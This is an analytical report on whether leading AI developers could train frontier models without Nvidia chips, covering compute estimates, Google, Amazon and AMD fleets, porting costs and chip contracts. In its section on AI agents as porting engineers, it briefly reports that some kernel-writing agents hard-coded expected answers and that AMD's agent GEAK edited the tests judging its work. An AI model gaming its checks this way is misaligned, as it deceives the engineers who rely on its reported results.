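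That range of 55% to 71% is close to Nvidia's share of the whole stock, but it is an average across developers whose shares differ sharply. A feature on every Nvidia chip would have covered nearly all the computing power of three of these developers, at most about 60% of Anthropic's, and probably only a small part of DeepMind's.

The split can change as developers buy and rent computing power. The five developers together used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, which left plenty for them to bid for. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an Nvidia data centre that xAI had built for itself, which raised the share of Anthropic's computing power that an Nvidia feature could reach. A developer that wanted to avoid the feature could instead rent other chips, such as Google's TPUs. Google says about half of its computing power for machine learning goes to its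 cloud business, which rents TPUs to outside customers and also serves Google's own models to companies.

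## Can a frontier model be trained without Nvidia chips?

Yes, Google already trains its Gemini models on its own TPUs, and Anthropic has access to enough Google and Amazon chips that it could probably train frontier models without Nvidia too. The public evidence for AMD's chips comes from much smaller training runs.

### How many chips a run needs

The number of operations in a training run is

*C* = *N* × *P* × *u* × *t*,

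where *N* is the number of chips, *P* is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, *u* is the fraction of that peak the job achieves, and *t* is the time in seconds. The fraction *u* is well below one because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

An H100 peaks at about 10^15 16-bit operations per second (more precisely, 989 trillion). If it achieves 40% of that for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it performs

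(9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 3.4 × 10^21 operations.

The largest training run on public record is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10^26 operations. A run of that size would take 146,000 H100s running for 100 days, and a run of 10^28 operations would take 2.9 million H100s for the same time. The number of operations in frontier runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, starting from Grok 4, it would reach 10^28 by about the middle of 2027.

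The table compares training runs of three sizes with three non-Nvidia chip fleets at the end of 2025, using estimates from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The three are Google's entire TPU fleet (3.7 million H100-equivalents), the Trainium2 chips at Amazon's Indiana campus (470,000) and Meta's AMD chips (460,000).

| Operations in the run | H100s needed for 100 days | Share of Google's TPUs | Share of Amazon's Indiana campus | Share of Meta's AMD chips |
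|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 1% | 6% | 6% |
| 5 × 10^26 | 146,000 | 4% | 31% | 32% |
| 10^28 | 2.9 million | 78% | 6 times the campus | 6 times the fleet |

These shares are rough. H100-equivalents compare chips' 8-bit speeds, but the example uses 16-bit operations, which an H100 performs half as fast, and the table assumes the same slowdown for other chips. A developer that trained entirely in 8-bit arithmetic might need only half as many chips. Epoch AI considers H100-equivalents most accurate for comparing chips in training, where computing speed is usually the bottleneck.

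A developer with too few chips can also run them for longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* treats a year as a soft upper limit on the length of a run. Over a full year, 10^28 operations would take 800,000 H100s instead of 2.9 million.

Some leading models take much less compute to train than Grok 4 did. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 operations each, including some that set new records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) adds that many took far less. The largest Claude models may be exceptions. But if 29,000 H100-equivalents are enough to train a record-setting model, many more fleets are large enough to do so.

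The final training run is a small part of what a frontier developer spends on computing. At $2 per H100-hour, close to what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic paid in 2024, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, most of it for research and development. A developer without Nvidia chips would therefore need other chips for its experiments as well. But if the rules on Nvidia chips restricted only large runs, a developer could keep using them for experiments and move just the final run to other chips.

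### How Google trains across pods

Google trained Gemini 3 Pro, its leading model of November 2025, on TPUs, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*. Google doesn't publish how many chips or operations its training runs use. The company probably also used TPUs to train its newest models, including Gemini 4 Argon, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists with a card dated October 2026. Google's *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU* describes training its models on the newest TPU generations as normal practice.

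Google groups TPUs into pods, in which the chips communicate over dedicated links instead of the ordinary data-centre network. Google trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of the first Gemini models, on TPUv4 chips, which come in pods of 4,096 divided into cubes of 64. Optical switches connect the cubes into a larger grid and can rearrange them in about ten seconds, so operators can swap in a spare cube when hardware fails. Data Center Dynamics reported that Google kept a few cubes in each pod free for this purpose and for maintenance during Gemini Ultra's training.

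One TPUv4 pod has a peak speed of about 1.1 × 10^18 16-bit operations per second, equal to about 1,140 H100s. Training Gemini Ultra took more than one pod, so Google combined pods in several data centres. A pod of the newer TPUv7 (Ironwood) has up to 9,216 chips, equal to about 21,000 H100s. Seven of these pods could match Grok 4's training run in 100 days, and two could perform more than 10^26 operations in that time.

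Training across pods works because pods communicate with each other much less often than the chips inside a pod do. The chips in a pod divide up one copy of the model, so they have to exchange intermediate results many times in each training step. The pods only have to average their gradients, once per step. Google found that its network between data centres was fast enough for this, with all the pods finishing each step together.

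A slower network would leave the chips idle for much of the time. Suppose two sites train a model with a trillion parameters, and each gradient takes up two bytes. At every step, each site has to send two terabytes to the other, which takes ten seconds over a link that carries 1.6 terabits per second in each direction. If the chips compute for 20 seconds and then wait for the exchange, they are idle a third of the time. They then average 27% of their peak speed instead of 40%, and matching Grok 4 in 100 days takes 219,000 H100s instead of 146,000. Engineers can recover some of this time by compressing the gradients or sending them while the chips are still computing. Distance adds little delay, since a signal crosses 1,000 kilometres of fibre in five milliseconds.

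These links between sites will probably matter more as runs grow. Computing power at the largest AI data centre has been doubling about every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to *Largest AI Data Center* (2026). If frontier runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will outgrow single sites unless they also last longer. Google has been training across sites since the first Gemini models.

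A pod also has to be available. Epoch AI estimates that only about 69% of Google's AI chips were installed and running at the end of 2025. DeepMind had about 46% of those (range 32% to 67%), and the rest served cloud customers, search, advertising and other products. If DeepMind had the same mix of chips as Google as a whole, it had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, eight times what Grok 4's run would have needed. That would have left enough for a run of that size even with most of them in use for answering users' questions or for experiments.

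### Project Rainier

Amazon's Project Rainier, built for Anthropic, is the largest known fleet of AI chips that aren't Nvidia's or Google's. When it opened in October 2025, Amazon said it had nearly half a million Trainium2 chips and expected to be using more than a million for Claude by the end of the year. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the first half-million were in seven buildings on a campus in Indiana. Epoch AI estimates that this campus had about 700,000 chips by the end of 2025, and it has since grown to the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s.

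*AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reports, citing a source familiar with the matter, that the project also extends to Mississippi and Pennsylvania. An Amazon engineer told Albergotti that its potential speed was 1,300 exaflops, or 1.3 × 10^21 operations per second. That matches the peak 8-bit speed of a million Trainium2 chips. If the peak speed for 16-bit work is half that, and the chips achieve 40% of it, the whole project could perform about 2.2 × 10^27 operations in 100 days, more than four times Grok 4's total.

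In practice, Anthropic can't devote the whole project to one run. Albergotti reported that most of the chips served Claude's users, and that Anthropic trained on a portion of them in the evenings, pausing when demand rose during the day. If training gets eight hours in every 24, a run needs three times as many chips to finish on the same date. Matching Grok 4's training compute in 100 days would then take 439,000 H100-equivalents, or 93% of the Indiana campus's capacity at the end of 2025. A run of 10^26 operations would take 88,000, or 19%. Anthropic may have changed this schedule since. It could also reserve chips for training if it accepted slower service for its users or rented other chips to serve them.

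Trainium2's fast links connect far fewer chips than a TPU pod's. Amazon puts 16 chips in a server and joins four servers into an "UltraServer" of 64 chips. A second, slower network connects UltraServers within and between data centres. When a model is too large to divide efficiently among 64 chips, this slower network has to carry some of the frequent exchanges between chips that Google can keep inside a pod. Good software can limit the slowdown, but the reliance on the slower network still makes Amazon's advertised speed harder to reach.

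It isn't clear how much of Claude's training happens on Trainium. Amazon says that Anthropic uses the chips to build, train and deploy its models, and that experience from training Claude influences the design of later chips, but it doesn't identify a Claude model that Anthropic trained entirely on Trainium. *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses Trainium2 and Trainium3 to serve customers and to produce "rollouts" for reinforcement learning. It adds that Trainium has historically been a poor fit for research on training, where engineers keep changing the model's design, though its software is improving quickly.

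Rollouts are a model's attempts at tasks such as writing a program or solving a mathematics problem. The developer scores the attempts and adjusts the model to make successful ones more likely. Generating rollouts is much the same work as answering users, so it suits chips designed for inference and needs less communication between groups of chips than pretraining does. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

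Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss, a measure of how well the raw model predicts text, doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. According to Radar Digital's account of Kaplan's data, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A developer could therefore make a substantially better model without another round of pretraining, and could produce the rollouts for reinforcement learning on Trainium. Governance features that stopped large pretraining runs on Nvidia's chips wouldn't prevent this.

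Anthropic also has TPUs, which Google has shown to work for pretraining. It rented some from Google in 2025, and CRN reported in September 2026 that it would receive a further gigawatt of chips from Broadcom. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* identifies these as Ironwood TPUs. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPUs provide about 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt of computing equipment, so a gigawatt would provide about a million, almost seven times what a run like Grok 4's needs. The number would be lower if the gigawatt includes cooling and other overheads. Together with Trainium chips for rollouts and for serving users, these TPUs would probably be enough for Anthropic to train a frontier model without Nvidia.

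### AMD's evidence is much smaller

The best-documented models trained on AMD chips come from Zyphra, an American AI company. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes how Zyphra pretrained ZAYA1-base on a cluster of AMD's MI300X chips connected by AMD network hardware. Zyphra adapted Megatron-LM, a training program developed by Nvidia, and adjusted the model's shape to suit the chips. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) covers a later model's pretraining and two further stages of training on the same kind of system.

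ZAYA1-8B has eight billion parameters, but only 0.7 billion of them are active for any one token (a word or piece of a word). A standard approximation puts training at six operations per active parameter per token. Even if Zyphra had used 15 trillion tokens, a very large amount for such a small model, pretraining would have taken

6 × (0.7 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6 × 10^22 operations.

Eighteen H100s could do that in 100 days. Grok 4's run was about 8,000 times larger, and a run of 10^26 operations would be about 1,600 times larger. A job on a few hundred or a few thousand chips doesn't test whether networking, software and fault recovery would work on 100,000. Zyphra's engineers don't claim that it does, and they leave tests on substantially larger models to future work.

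Meta probably comes closest to having enough AMD chips to train a frontier model. Epoch AI estimates that it owned between 345,000 and 612,000 H100-equivalents of them at the end of 2025, about a fifth of its total. About three-quarters of Meta's chips were running then. If the same was true of its AMD chips, even the low estimate would leave more than 250,000 H100-equivalents in operation, on paper enough for a training run like Grok 4's. But Meta uses much of its computing power to choose the posts and advertisements its users see. Epoch AI's data also don't show whether the AMD chips sit in one large training cluster or in many smaller groups.

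Meta's known large training runs used Nvidia chips. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s in 2024, then built a cluster of 100,000 for its next models. *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since got one of its models running on AMD's newer MI355X within about three days, but only for processing users' prompts. AMD's hardware may well be capable of frontier training, but nobody has yet shown this publicly.

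### Custom chips and Huawei

The custom chips from Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are still too few or too new for a large training run. Anthropic is also helping to design a chip, but Martindale (2026), in *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs*, describes it as an inference chip. Such chips could still free TPUs or Trainium chips for training by taking over the work of serving users.

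Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November 2026 estimate that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Amazon's Indiana campus has about 700,000 H100-equivalents, so Colossus 2 must have at least that many, and Horinger should have at least 49,000. If Horinger's Ascend chips also achieved 40% of their peak speed, they could perform 1.7 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. That is a third of the operations used to train Grok 4, but more than most of the 2026 Claude models took.

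Chinese developers still seem to prefer Nvidia for their largest runs. Levi Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (July 2026) reported that domestic companies had taken more than half of the Chinese market without displacing Nvidia from this work. Horinger's size suggests that a developer cut off from Nvidia could still train a large model if the software and the links between chips were good enough.

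### Which fleets are ready, and for whom

The verdicts below are for a run the size of Grok 4's, 5 × 10^26 operations in 100 days.

| Chips | Evidence from training | Main users | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | Complete Gemini models, across several sites | Google DeepMind, Anthropic, other cloud customers | Ready |
| Amazon Trainium | Part of Claude's training, mainly rollouts in the most specific account | Anthropic, Amazon, other cloud customers | Nearly ready: enough chips, but no public example of a complete frontier run |
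| AMD Instinct | Models of up to about eight billion parameters | Meta and other buyers | Unproven at this scale |
| Custom chips from OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft | No known frontier run | Mostly their designers | Not ready |
| Huawei Ascend | Horinger is probably too small for this run in 100 days, but large enough for 10^26 operations | Chinese developers | Possible only for smaller or longer runs |

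A developer that wants to avoid Nvidia therefore depends mostly on Google and Amazon. Epoch AI's central estimates imply that Google's cloud business had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents of running chips at the end of 2025, excluding DeepMind's share. That total includes both Nvidia chips and TPUs, and Anthropic was already renting part of it. For one training run like Grok 4's, a new developer would have needed TPUs equal to about 13% of the total, with fast links between them.

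Use of Trainium was even more concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that if Trainium2 supplied half of Anthropic's computing power, measured in electricity, Anthropic was using about 58% of all the Trainium2 chips Amazon had deployed. Access may be widening, since *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) describes Amazon as now selling the chips designed by its subsidiary Annapurna Labs. But a developer without a large contract is limited in practice by whether Google or Amazon will set aside tens of thousands of connected chips for months.

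## What does it cost a developer to leave Nvidia's software?

A developer that secures enough chips from Google, Amazon or AMD still has to make its software run well on them. This porting can now take days or weeks for a standard model on a few chips. It would probably cost a large laboratory between $60 million and $800 million for frontier training, most of it for chips to test on.

### From model to chip

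Developers write models in a framework, a library that describes a model as a series of operations on large arrays of numbers. PyTorch, which Meta started, is the most popular, used by an estimated 85% of AI applications (Сизов, 2026, *Google приєднався до Amazon у атаці на Nvidia*). Google's own framework is JAX. A compiler translates the operations into instructions for a particular chip, and often merges operations so that the chip accesses its memory less. Small programs called kernels carry out the operations on the chip. A communication library moves data between chips, and a driver lets the server's main processor send work to the chips.

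CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, covers nearly everything below the framework. It includes a language for writing kernels, a compiler, debugging tools and large libraries of ready-made kernels. AMD's ROCm has much the same structure, and its kernel language, HIP, closely resembles CUDA's. Google relies more on its compiler, XLA, and its engineers write kernels by hand only where XLA's output is too slow. Amazon's equivalent is Neuron.

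| Layer | Nvidia | AMD | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch, JAX | PyTorch, JAX | JAX, or PyTorch through TorchTPU | PyTorch through TorchNeuron, JAX |
| Compiler | CUDA compiler, Triton | HIP compiler, Triton | XLA | Neuron compiler |
| Hand-written kernels | CUDA, Triton | HIP, Triton | Pallas | Neuron Kernel Interface |
| Communication | NCCL | RCCL, MoRI | XLA, over the links in a pod | Neuron's own library |
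| Driver | Nvidia's | AMD's, part of ROCm | Google's | Amazon's, part of Neuron |

In principle, a model written purely in PyTorch could run on any of these chips. But Nvidia's chips were already standard in AI research when Meta started PyTorch, so Meta's engineers designed many of its features around them. Large laboratories also write their own CUDA kernels, which won't run on other chipmakers' hardware without translation.

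### One port, step by step

A developer moving a PyTorch model from Nvidia chips to another kind must first get it to run at all. This used to be hard on TPUs. Google's earlier adapter, PyTorch/XLA, required developers to mark which parts of their code to compile. It also required every chip to run identical code, so developers had to remove small exceptions, such as a logging routine that ran on only one chip (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026, *TorchTPU*).

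TorchTPU, which Google and Meta released as open source in October 2026, removes most of that work. *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026) reports that a developer can get a model running by changing the device name in the code from "cuda" to "tpu", and that the team checked this on the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. Amazon released TorchNeuron in the same week, and *Amazon challenges Nvidia's software advantage with new tool* (Bishop, 2026) describes a similarly small configuration change for Trainium.

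Next, the developer has to check that the new chips give nearly the same results as the old ones. The results won't match exactly, because computers round after each addition and different chips add numbers in different orders. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice leaves 256, but adding the two 1s first and then 256 gives 258. Kernels usually keep running totals in a more precise format to limit these errors. Engineers have to decide whether any remaining difference comes from harmless rounding or a bug, often by training a small model on both kinds of chip and comparing its progress.

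Bugs of this kind can be hard to notice. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026), a review by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes an AMD kernel that read memory nobody had set to a starting value. The model that used it wrote fluent text but got every problem wrong on a test of school mathematics. AMD fixed that bug in June 2026. A month later, one setting still produced a score of about 80% on the test, compared with 94% at every other setting. A fault like this in a training run could spoil weeks of work, because the only symptom might be that the model learns a little more slowly than it should.

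A model that runs correctly on a new chip may still run slower than it could, because its developers chose its dimensions to suit Nvidia hardware. Many models, for example, split a step called attention into "heads" of 64 numbers each, while current TPUs multiply matrices most efficiently in blocks of 128 or 256. A developer training a new model can choose 128, but one continuing to train an existing model can't change the size so easily and may have to write a special kernel instead. Basile and colleagues recommend getting correct results first and looking for such mismatches afterwards.

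The engineers also have to tune communication between chips. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes an example from serving a model on TPUs. In each layer, the software collected two small sets of data from all the chips, one after the other. Google's engineers combined the two, which saved about 80 microseconds per layer, or 4.64 milliseconds over the 58 layers of DeepSeek-V3. In training, one slow exchange can hold up thousands of chips. According to 智东西's *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家* (2026), Google says it has tested TorchTPU training on up to 8,000 Ironwood chips, which is a little less than one full pod.

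Finally, the staff have to learn how the new system fails. XLA compiles a program for arrays of a fixed size, so a batch of unusually long text can make a TPU job pause to compile again. On AMD's chips, the typical problem has been combining techniques for spreading a model over many chips. Shan and colleagues found that these techniques worked alone but often broke when engineers used several together. AMD had fixed many of these combinations by July 2026, but whether a given one worked still depended on the model and the network.

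Tuning and testing seem to take most of the time. Ibarra and colleagues report that making the first large model run fast on the new TPU software took hundreds of engineering hours. Most of the changes they describe concern kernels and communication, and the work covered only inference. Training also requires computing gradients, which needs its own kernels, and recovering from hardware faults during runs that last months.

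### How fast the alternatives run

SemiAnalysis has published the most detailed independent comparisons. In late 2024, after testing AMD's MI300X, it called AMD's software broken and gave the company no chance of catching up with Nvidia. By May 2025, the better choice between the two companies' chips depended on the task, according to six months of comparisons in *AMD vs NVIDIA Inference Benchmark* (Chen, Patel and colleagues, 2025). Shan and colleagues now give AMD a "great chance of success" if it can solve its production problems and give its software teams enough chips for testing. In March 2026, fixes to AMD's code alone made one large model respond up to 18 times faster in under 30 days.

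The results were still uneven in an August 2026 test. For *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) recorded 393 coding sessions in which SemiAnalysis staff used an AI agent, then replayed them on AMD and Nvidia chips. They compared speed and cost with different numbers of simultaneous users.

| Model | AMD's MI355X against Nvidia's chips |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Close to the B200 on performance per dollar until Nvidia's software improved in late August |
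| Kimi K3 | Better value than Nvidia's GB300 racks for tasks that took 40 to 60 seconds, using AMD's own serving program |
| GLM 5.3 | Nvidia up to 5 times more cost-efficient at high speed on open-source software, but AMD ahead in places with its own program |
| Qwen3.5 397B | Nvidia over 20 times better at one speed setting on the same open-source software |

The Nvidia chips differ from row to row, but the AMD chip is always the MI355X. On GLM 5.3, switching to a different serving program took the MI355X from far behind to ahead in places, so much of the spread probably comes from software. The MI355X did best with AMD's own serving program, which lacks features that most AI laboratories want in production. Software also holds back Nvidia's older chips, though to a lesser extent. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* attributes the Hopper chips' poor results on that model to a lack of specially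 tuned kernels, which nobody had worked on.

TPUs did well in their first independent test, in September 2026. Ibarra and colleagues served Qwen3.5 397B in 8-bit arithmetic on Google's Ironwood TPU and on Nvidia's Blackwell B200 and B300, with about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output per request. At 100 tokens per second for each user, a million tokens cost $0.181 on Ironwood, $0.222 on the B200 and $0.276 on the B300. At 20 tokens per second, Ironwood gave 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200.

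Most of that advantage came from price, since Ironwood was slower than the Nvidia chips at most settings. The prices were SemiAnalysis's estimates of what a very large buyer would pay to own and run the chips, so a small customer renting TPUs might see no saving. Google's engineers had also carefully tuned this model. Nvidia kept its lead in 4-bit arithmetic, which Ironwood doesn't support directly. Its GB300 racks were also about 30% better value at medium response times with a more advanced way of dividing up the work.

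These tests measured inference, so they are a fair guide to reinforcement learning, where much of the work is generating rollouts, but a weaker guide to pretraining. Independent tests of training are much scarcer. Google reports that TorchTPU reached up to 52% of Ironwood's peak speed when training Qwen3-8B. That would be excellent for a frontier run, but Qwen3-8B has only eight billion parameters, and larger models are harder to divide among chips. Neither SemiAnalysis test included Trainium, so the public evidence on its speed comes mainly from Amazon and its customers.

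### AI agents as porting engineers

Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to get its inference software running on AMD's MI355X. Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* (2026) reports how Anthropic's chief computing officer, Tom Brown, described the work at an AMD event in July 2026. He said one engineer connected a rack of the chips to Claude, told it to get the machine working and left for the weekend, during which performance rose steadily. Anthropic turned down AMD's offer of engineering help. Brown was speaking as a new partner of AMD, so he had little reason to dwell on difficulties, and he was describing inference on one rack. Still, a company with a secret, heavily customised model finished in a weekend a job that would once have required a team of specialists.

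Small teams report similar gains. SemiAnalysis uses agents to get new models running on AMD and Nvidia chips on the day they come out. An agent finds the published settings, starts the tests, reads any error messages and often fixes the bug itself. Shan and colleagues say their team of two and a half engineers couldn't have worked at this pace three to six months earlier.

Formal tests give lower scores, partly because they use older models. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) tested how well models translate PyTorch operations into HIP kernels for AMD chips. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, produced code that compiled 75.5% of the time but gave correct results only 24.0% of the time. A much smaller model that the researchers trained for the task gave correct results 34.0% of the time. Newer models would probably do much better. The gap between compiling and being correct matters more than either score,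 because a kernel that runs but gives wrong answers is harder to catch than one that fails to start.

Reported speed-ups also need to be read with care. *LLM4LLM* (2026) collects results on KernelBench, a standard test of AI-written kernels. One system, KernelBlaster, made kernels 10.2 times faster by the ordinary average but only 2.6 times faster by the geometric mean, which is less distorted by a few very large gains. Some agents also write in the expected answers instead of doing the computation, and AMD had to stop its own kernel-writing agent, GEAK, from editing the tests that judged its work. Shan and colleagues say that generating a kernel is easier than getting a speed figure that can be trusted. With the tests protected, one of GEAK's rewrites made a whole serving job on the MI355X about 22% faster.

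Agents shift some of the cost of leaving from engineers to chips. Each agent needs hardware to test its code on, and one engineer may run dozens of agents at once. AMD's engineers already complain that they don't have enough chips, and Shan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia has more than ten times as many set aside for its own developers. Agents also improve Nvidia's software. In *Making LLMs Optimize Multi-Scenario CUDA Kernels Like Experts* (2026), a team of agents wrote CUDA kernels that in several cases were competitive with hand-tuned libraries. Agents therefore make it cheaper to leave CUDA but may not close the gap in speed.

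### What still holds buyers

Most of Nvidia's advantage may now come from what others have built around its chips. vLLM and SGLang, the two main open-source programs for serving models, focus on Nvidia when a new model comes out. Ibarra and colleagues call their early support for AMD "passable" and expect similar support for TPUs soon. A lab using Nvidia chips gets this work for free, while one using other chips may have to do some of it itself or wait.

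Staff expertise also makes it harder to leave Nvidia. An engineer who has spent years on CUDA knows from experience why a job has stalled, and has to relearn much of that on a TPU. Moving to AMD is easier at first because HIP is so similar to CUDA, but AMD's next chip, the MI455X, has a completely different instruction set from the MI355X, so engineers have to redo much of their low-level tuning. Nvidia's Rubin is much closer to Blackwell, so kernels carry over more easily between them.

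Nvidia chips are also easier to rent and to sell. Nearly every cloud company offers them, so a customer can switch suppliers without changing its own code. Trainium customers depend mainly on Amazon, and TPU customers mainly on Google, although Google has begun selling TPUs outright. The owner of a used Nvidia cluster can offer it to almost any developer, whereas a TPU cluster appeals only to those who have already ported their software. Nvidia chips should therefore hold their value better, and lenders should be more willing to accept them as collateral.

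Rental prices suggest that customers will pay more to keep using Nvidia's software. Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA HGX B200* (2026) puts the average on-demand price of a B200 at $7.80 an hour, against $4.71 for an MI355X, even though the AMD chip was faster on two of the three models tested, by 30% and 27%. The B200 was faster on the third except under heavy load. Some of the price difference may reflect a shortage of Nvidia chips, but part of it is probably what customers pay to avoid porting their code.

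### An estimate of the one-off cost

The main costs of a port are engineers' pay, chips to test on, and a full-scale trial to find faults that appear only on very large clusters. The estimate below assumes that each chip costs $4.71 an hour and that each engineer costs $500,000 a year at a small laboratory and $1 million at a large one, including overheads.

The small laboratory's low case is two engineers working for a month, or about 350 hours, which is in line with the hundreds of hours that the first TPU model took. Its high case is about 15 times as much work because it covers training as well as inference, plus some custom kernels. For the large laboratory, the test clusters of 2,000 and 8,000 chips are based on AMD's plans for its own software teams. AMD was adding 2,000 chips in July 2026 and another 6,000 later in the year, and Shan and colleagues thought even that was too few.

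The estimate of how long the large laboratory would need is less well supported. OpenAI had run models on AMD's new Helios racks for three months by July 2026 and planned to deploy the racks at massive scale from the end of the year, which suggests about six months or a little more. Google and Meta took about 16 months to develop TorchTPU and release it as open source, so 18 months is a reasonable allowance for a developer that has to build missing software itself.

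| | Small, low | Small, high | Large, low | Large, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers and time | 2 for 1 month | 5 for 6 months | 20 for 6 months | 100 for 18 months |
| Pay | $0.08 million | $1.25 million | $10 million | $150 million |
| Test chips over the same time | 16: $0.06 million | 128: $2.6 million | 2,000: $41 million | 8,000: $495 million |
| Full-size trial | None | None | 30,000 chips for 3 days: $10 million | 100,000 chips for 2 weeks: $158 million |
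| Total | $0.14 million | $3.9 million | $61 million | $803 million |

The ranges are wide because the cost depends heavily on how far the model departs from standard PyTorch and how complete the new chip's software is. A large laboratory would probably fall in the lower half of its range, because it pays less than the on-demand price and can do useful work on many of the test chips between tests. Google has already paid this cost for TPUs, and Anthropic has paid much of it for both TPUs and Trainium. OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, which train mainly on Nvidia chips, have more of it left to pay.

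A lasting loss of speed could cost more than the port. At $2 per H100-hour, a run like Grok 4's would cost about $700 million if the chips achieved 40% of their peak speed. If they achieved only 30% with the ported software, the run would need a third more chip time, which would add about $230 million. Every later run of that size would have the same extra cost until engineers closed the gap. A cheaper chip could offset some or all of the extra cost.

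The financial cost of porting would not be enough to keep a leading laboratory on Nvidia. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the low estimate of the porting cost is 0.7% of six months' computing spending, and the high estimate is 3% of eighteen months' spending. The delay may matter more, though a laboratory can keep training on its Nvidia chips while it ports, as long as the rules let it. For a small laboratory, the main constraint is staff. A start-up with 20 engineers that assigned five of them to a port for six months would lose a quarter of its engineering capacity during that time.

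## Which chips have the leading AI developers contracted for?

Google already trains without Nvidia chips, and Anthropic has contracted for enough TPUs and Trainium chips to do the same. Meta buys from several chipmakers. OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Microsoft still depend on Nvidia for training, although OpenAI has announced agreements for at least as much capacity from AMD and Broadcom as it plans to get from Nvidia.

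### What counts as a contract

AI companies use the word "deal" for different arrangements. A letter of intent records a plan that either side can drop. An "up to" figure is a maximum, and the buyer may take much less. A minimum commitment obliges the buyer to pay even for capacity it doesn't use. Under any of these, a developer can't train on the chips until they are installed and powered, often a year or more after the announcement.

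Most announcements give the size of a deal in gigawatts of electricity. One gigawatt of Google's TPUs is equivalent to roughly a million H100s. Other chips provide different amounts of computing power per gigawatt, and some totals include electricity for cooling, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

| Developer | Supplier and chips | Date | Size | Disclosed use | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
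| OpenAI | Nvidia | Sept 2025 | Letter of intent for at least 10 GW; now about 12 GW by 2030 | Training and inference | Partly in operation |
| OpenAI | AMD Instinct | Oct 2025 | 6 GW, with share warrants | Inference | First racks in use; large deployment planned from the end of 2026 |
| OpenAI | Broadcom, OpenAI's own chip | Oct 2025 | 10 GW | Inference (first chip) | Shipping since mid-2026 |
| OpenAI | Google TPU | Oct 2026 | Unknown | Both, judging by a job listing | Plan without final terms |
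| Anthropic | Google TPU | Oct 2025 | Up to 1 million chips, over 1 GW | No split given | Due online during 2026 |
| Anthropic | Google's cloud | Mar 2026 | At least $121.3 billion to July 2033 | No split given | Under way since April 2026 |
| Anthropic | Broadcom, TPU | 2026 | $161.2 billion of five-year leases | No split given | First gigawatt under way; 3.5 GW from 2027 |
| Anthropic | Amazon, mainly Trainium | Apr 2026 | At least $110.0 billion to April 2036 | Both | In operation and growing |
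| Anthropic | Microsoft, Nvidia chips | Nov 2025 | At least $44.9 billion to June 2033 | No split given | Minimum runs from November 2026 |
| Anthropic | SpaceXAI, Nvidia chips | May–Oct 2026 | Up to $120.5 billion into 2029 | No split given | In operation; full delivery due December 2026 |
| Anthropic | AMD Instinct | July 2026 | Up to 2 GW | No split given | First gigawatt due in the first half of 2027 |
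| Google | Broadcom, TPU | Ongoing | Tens of billions of dollars a year | Both | In operation |
| Meta | Nvidia | Feb 2026 | Millions of chips | No split given | Rubin chips due from late 2026 |
| Meta | AMD Instinct | Feb 2026 | 6 GW | No split given | First shipments due in the second half of 2026 |
| Meta | Google TPU | Feb 2026 | Multi-year rental worth billions of dollars | Developing new models | Signed, according to press reports |
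| Meta | Broadcom, Meta's own chip | Ongoing | Unknown | Inference and recommendations | Production shipments expected |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia | Ongoing | 0.62 million H100-equivalents in use at the end of 2025 | Both | In operation |
| Microsoft | Nvidia, AMD and its own chip | Ongoing | About 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025 | Both | In operation |

The rows can't simply be added up. Anthropic's million TPUs, for example, probably overlap with its later agreements with Google and Broadcom.

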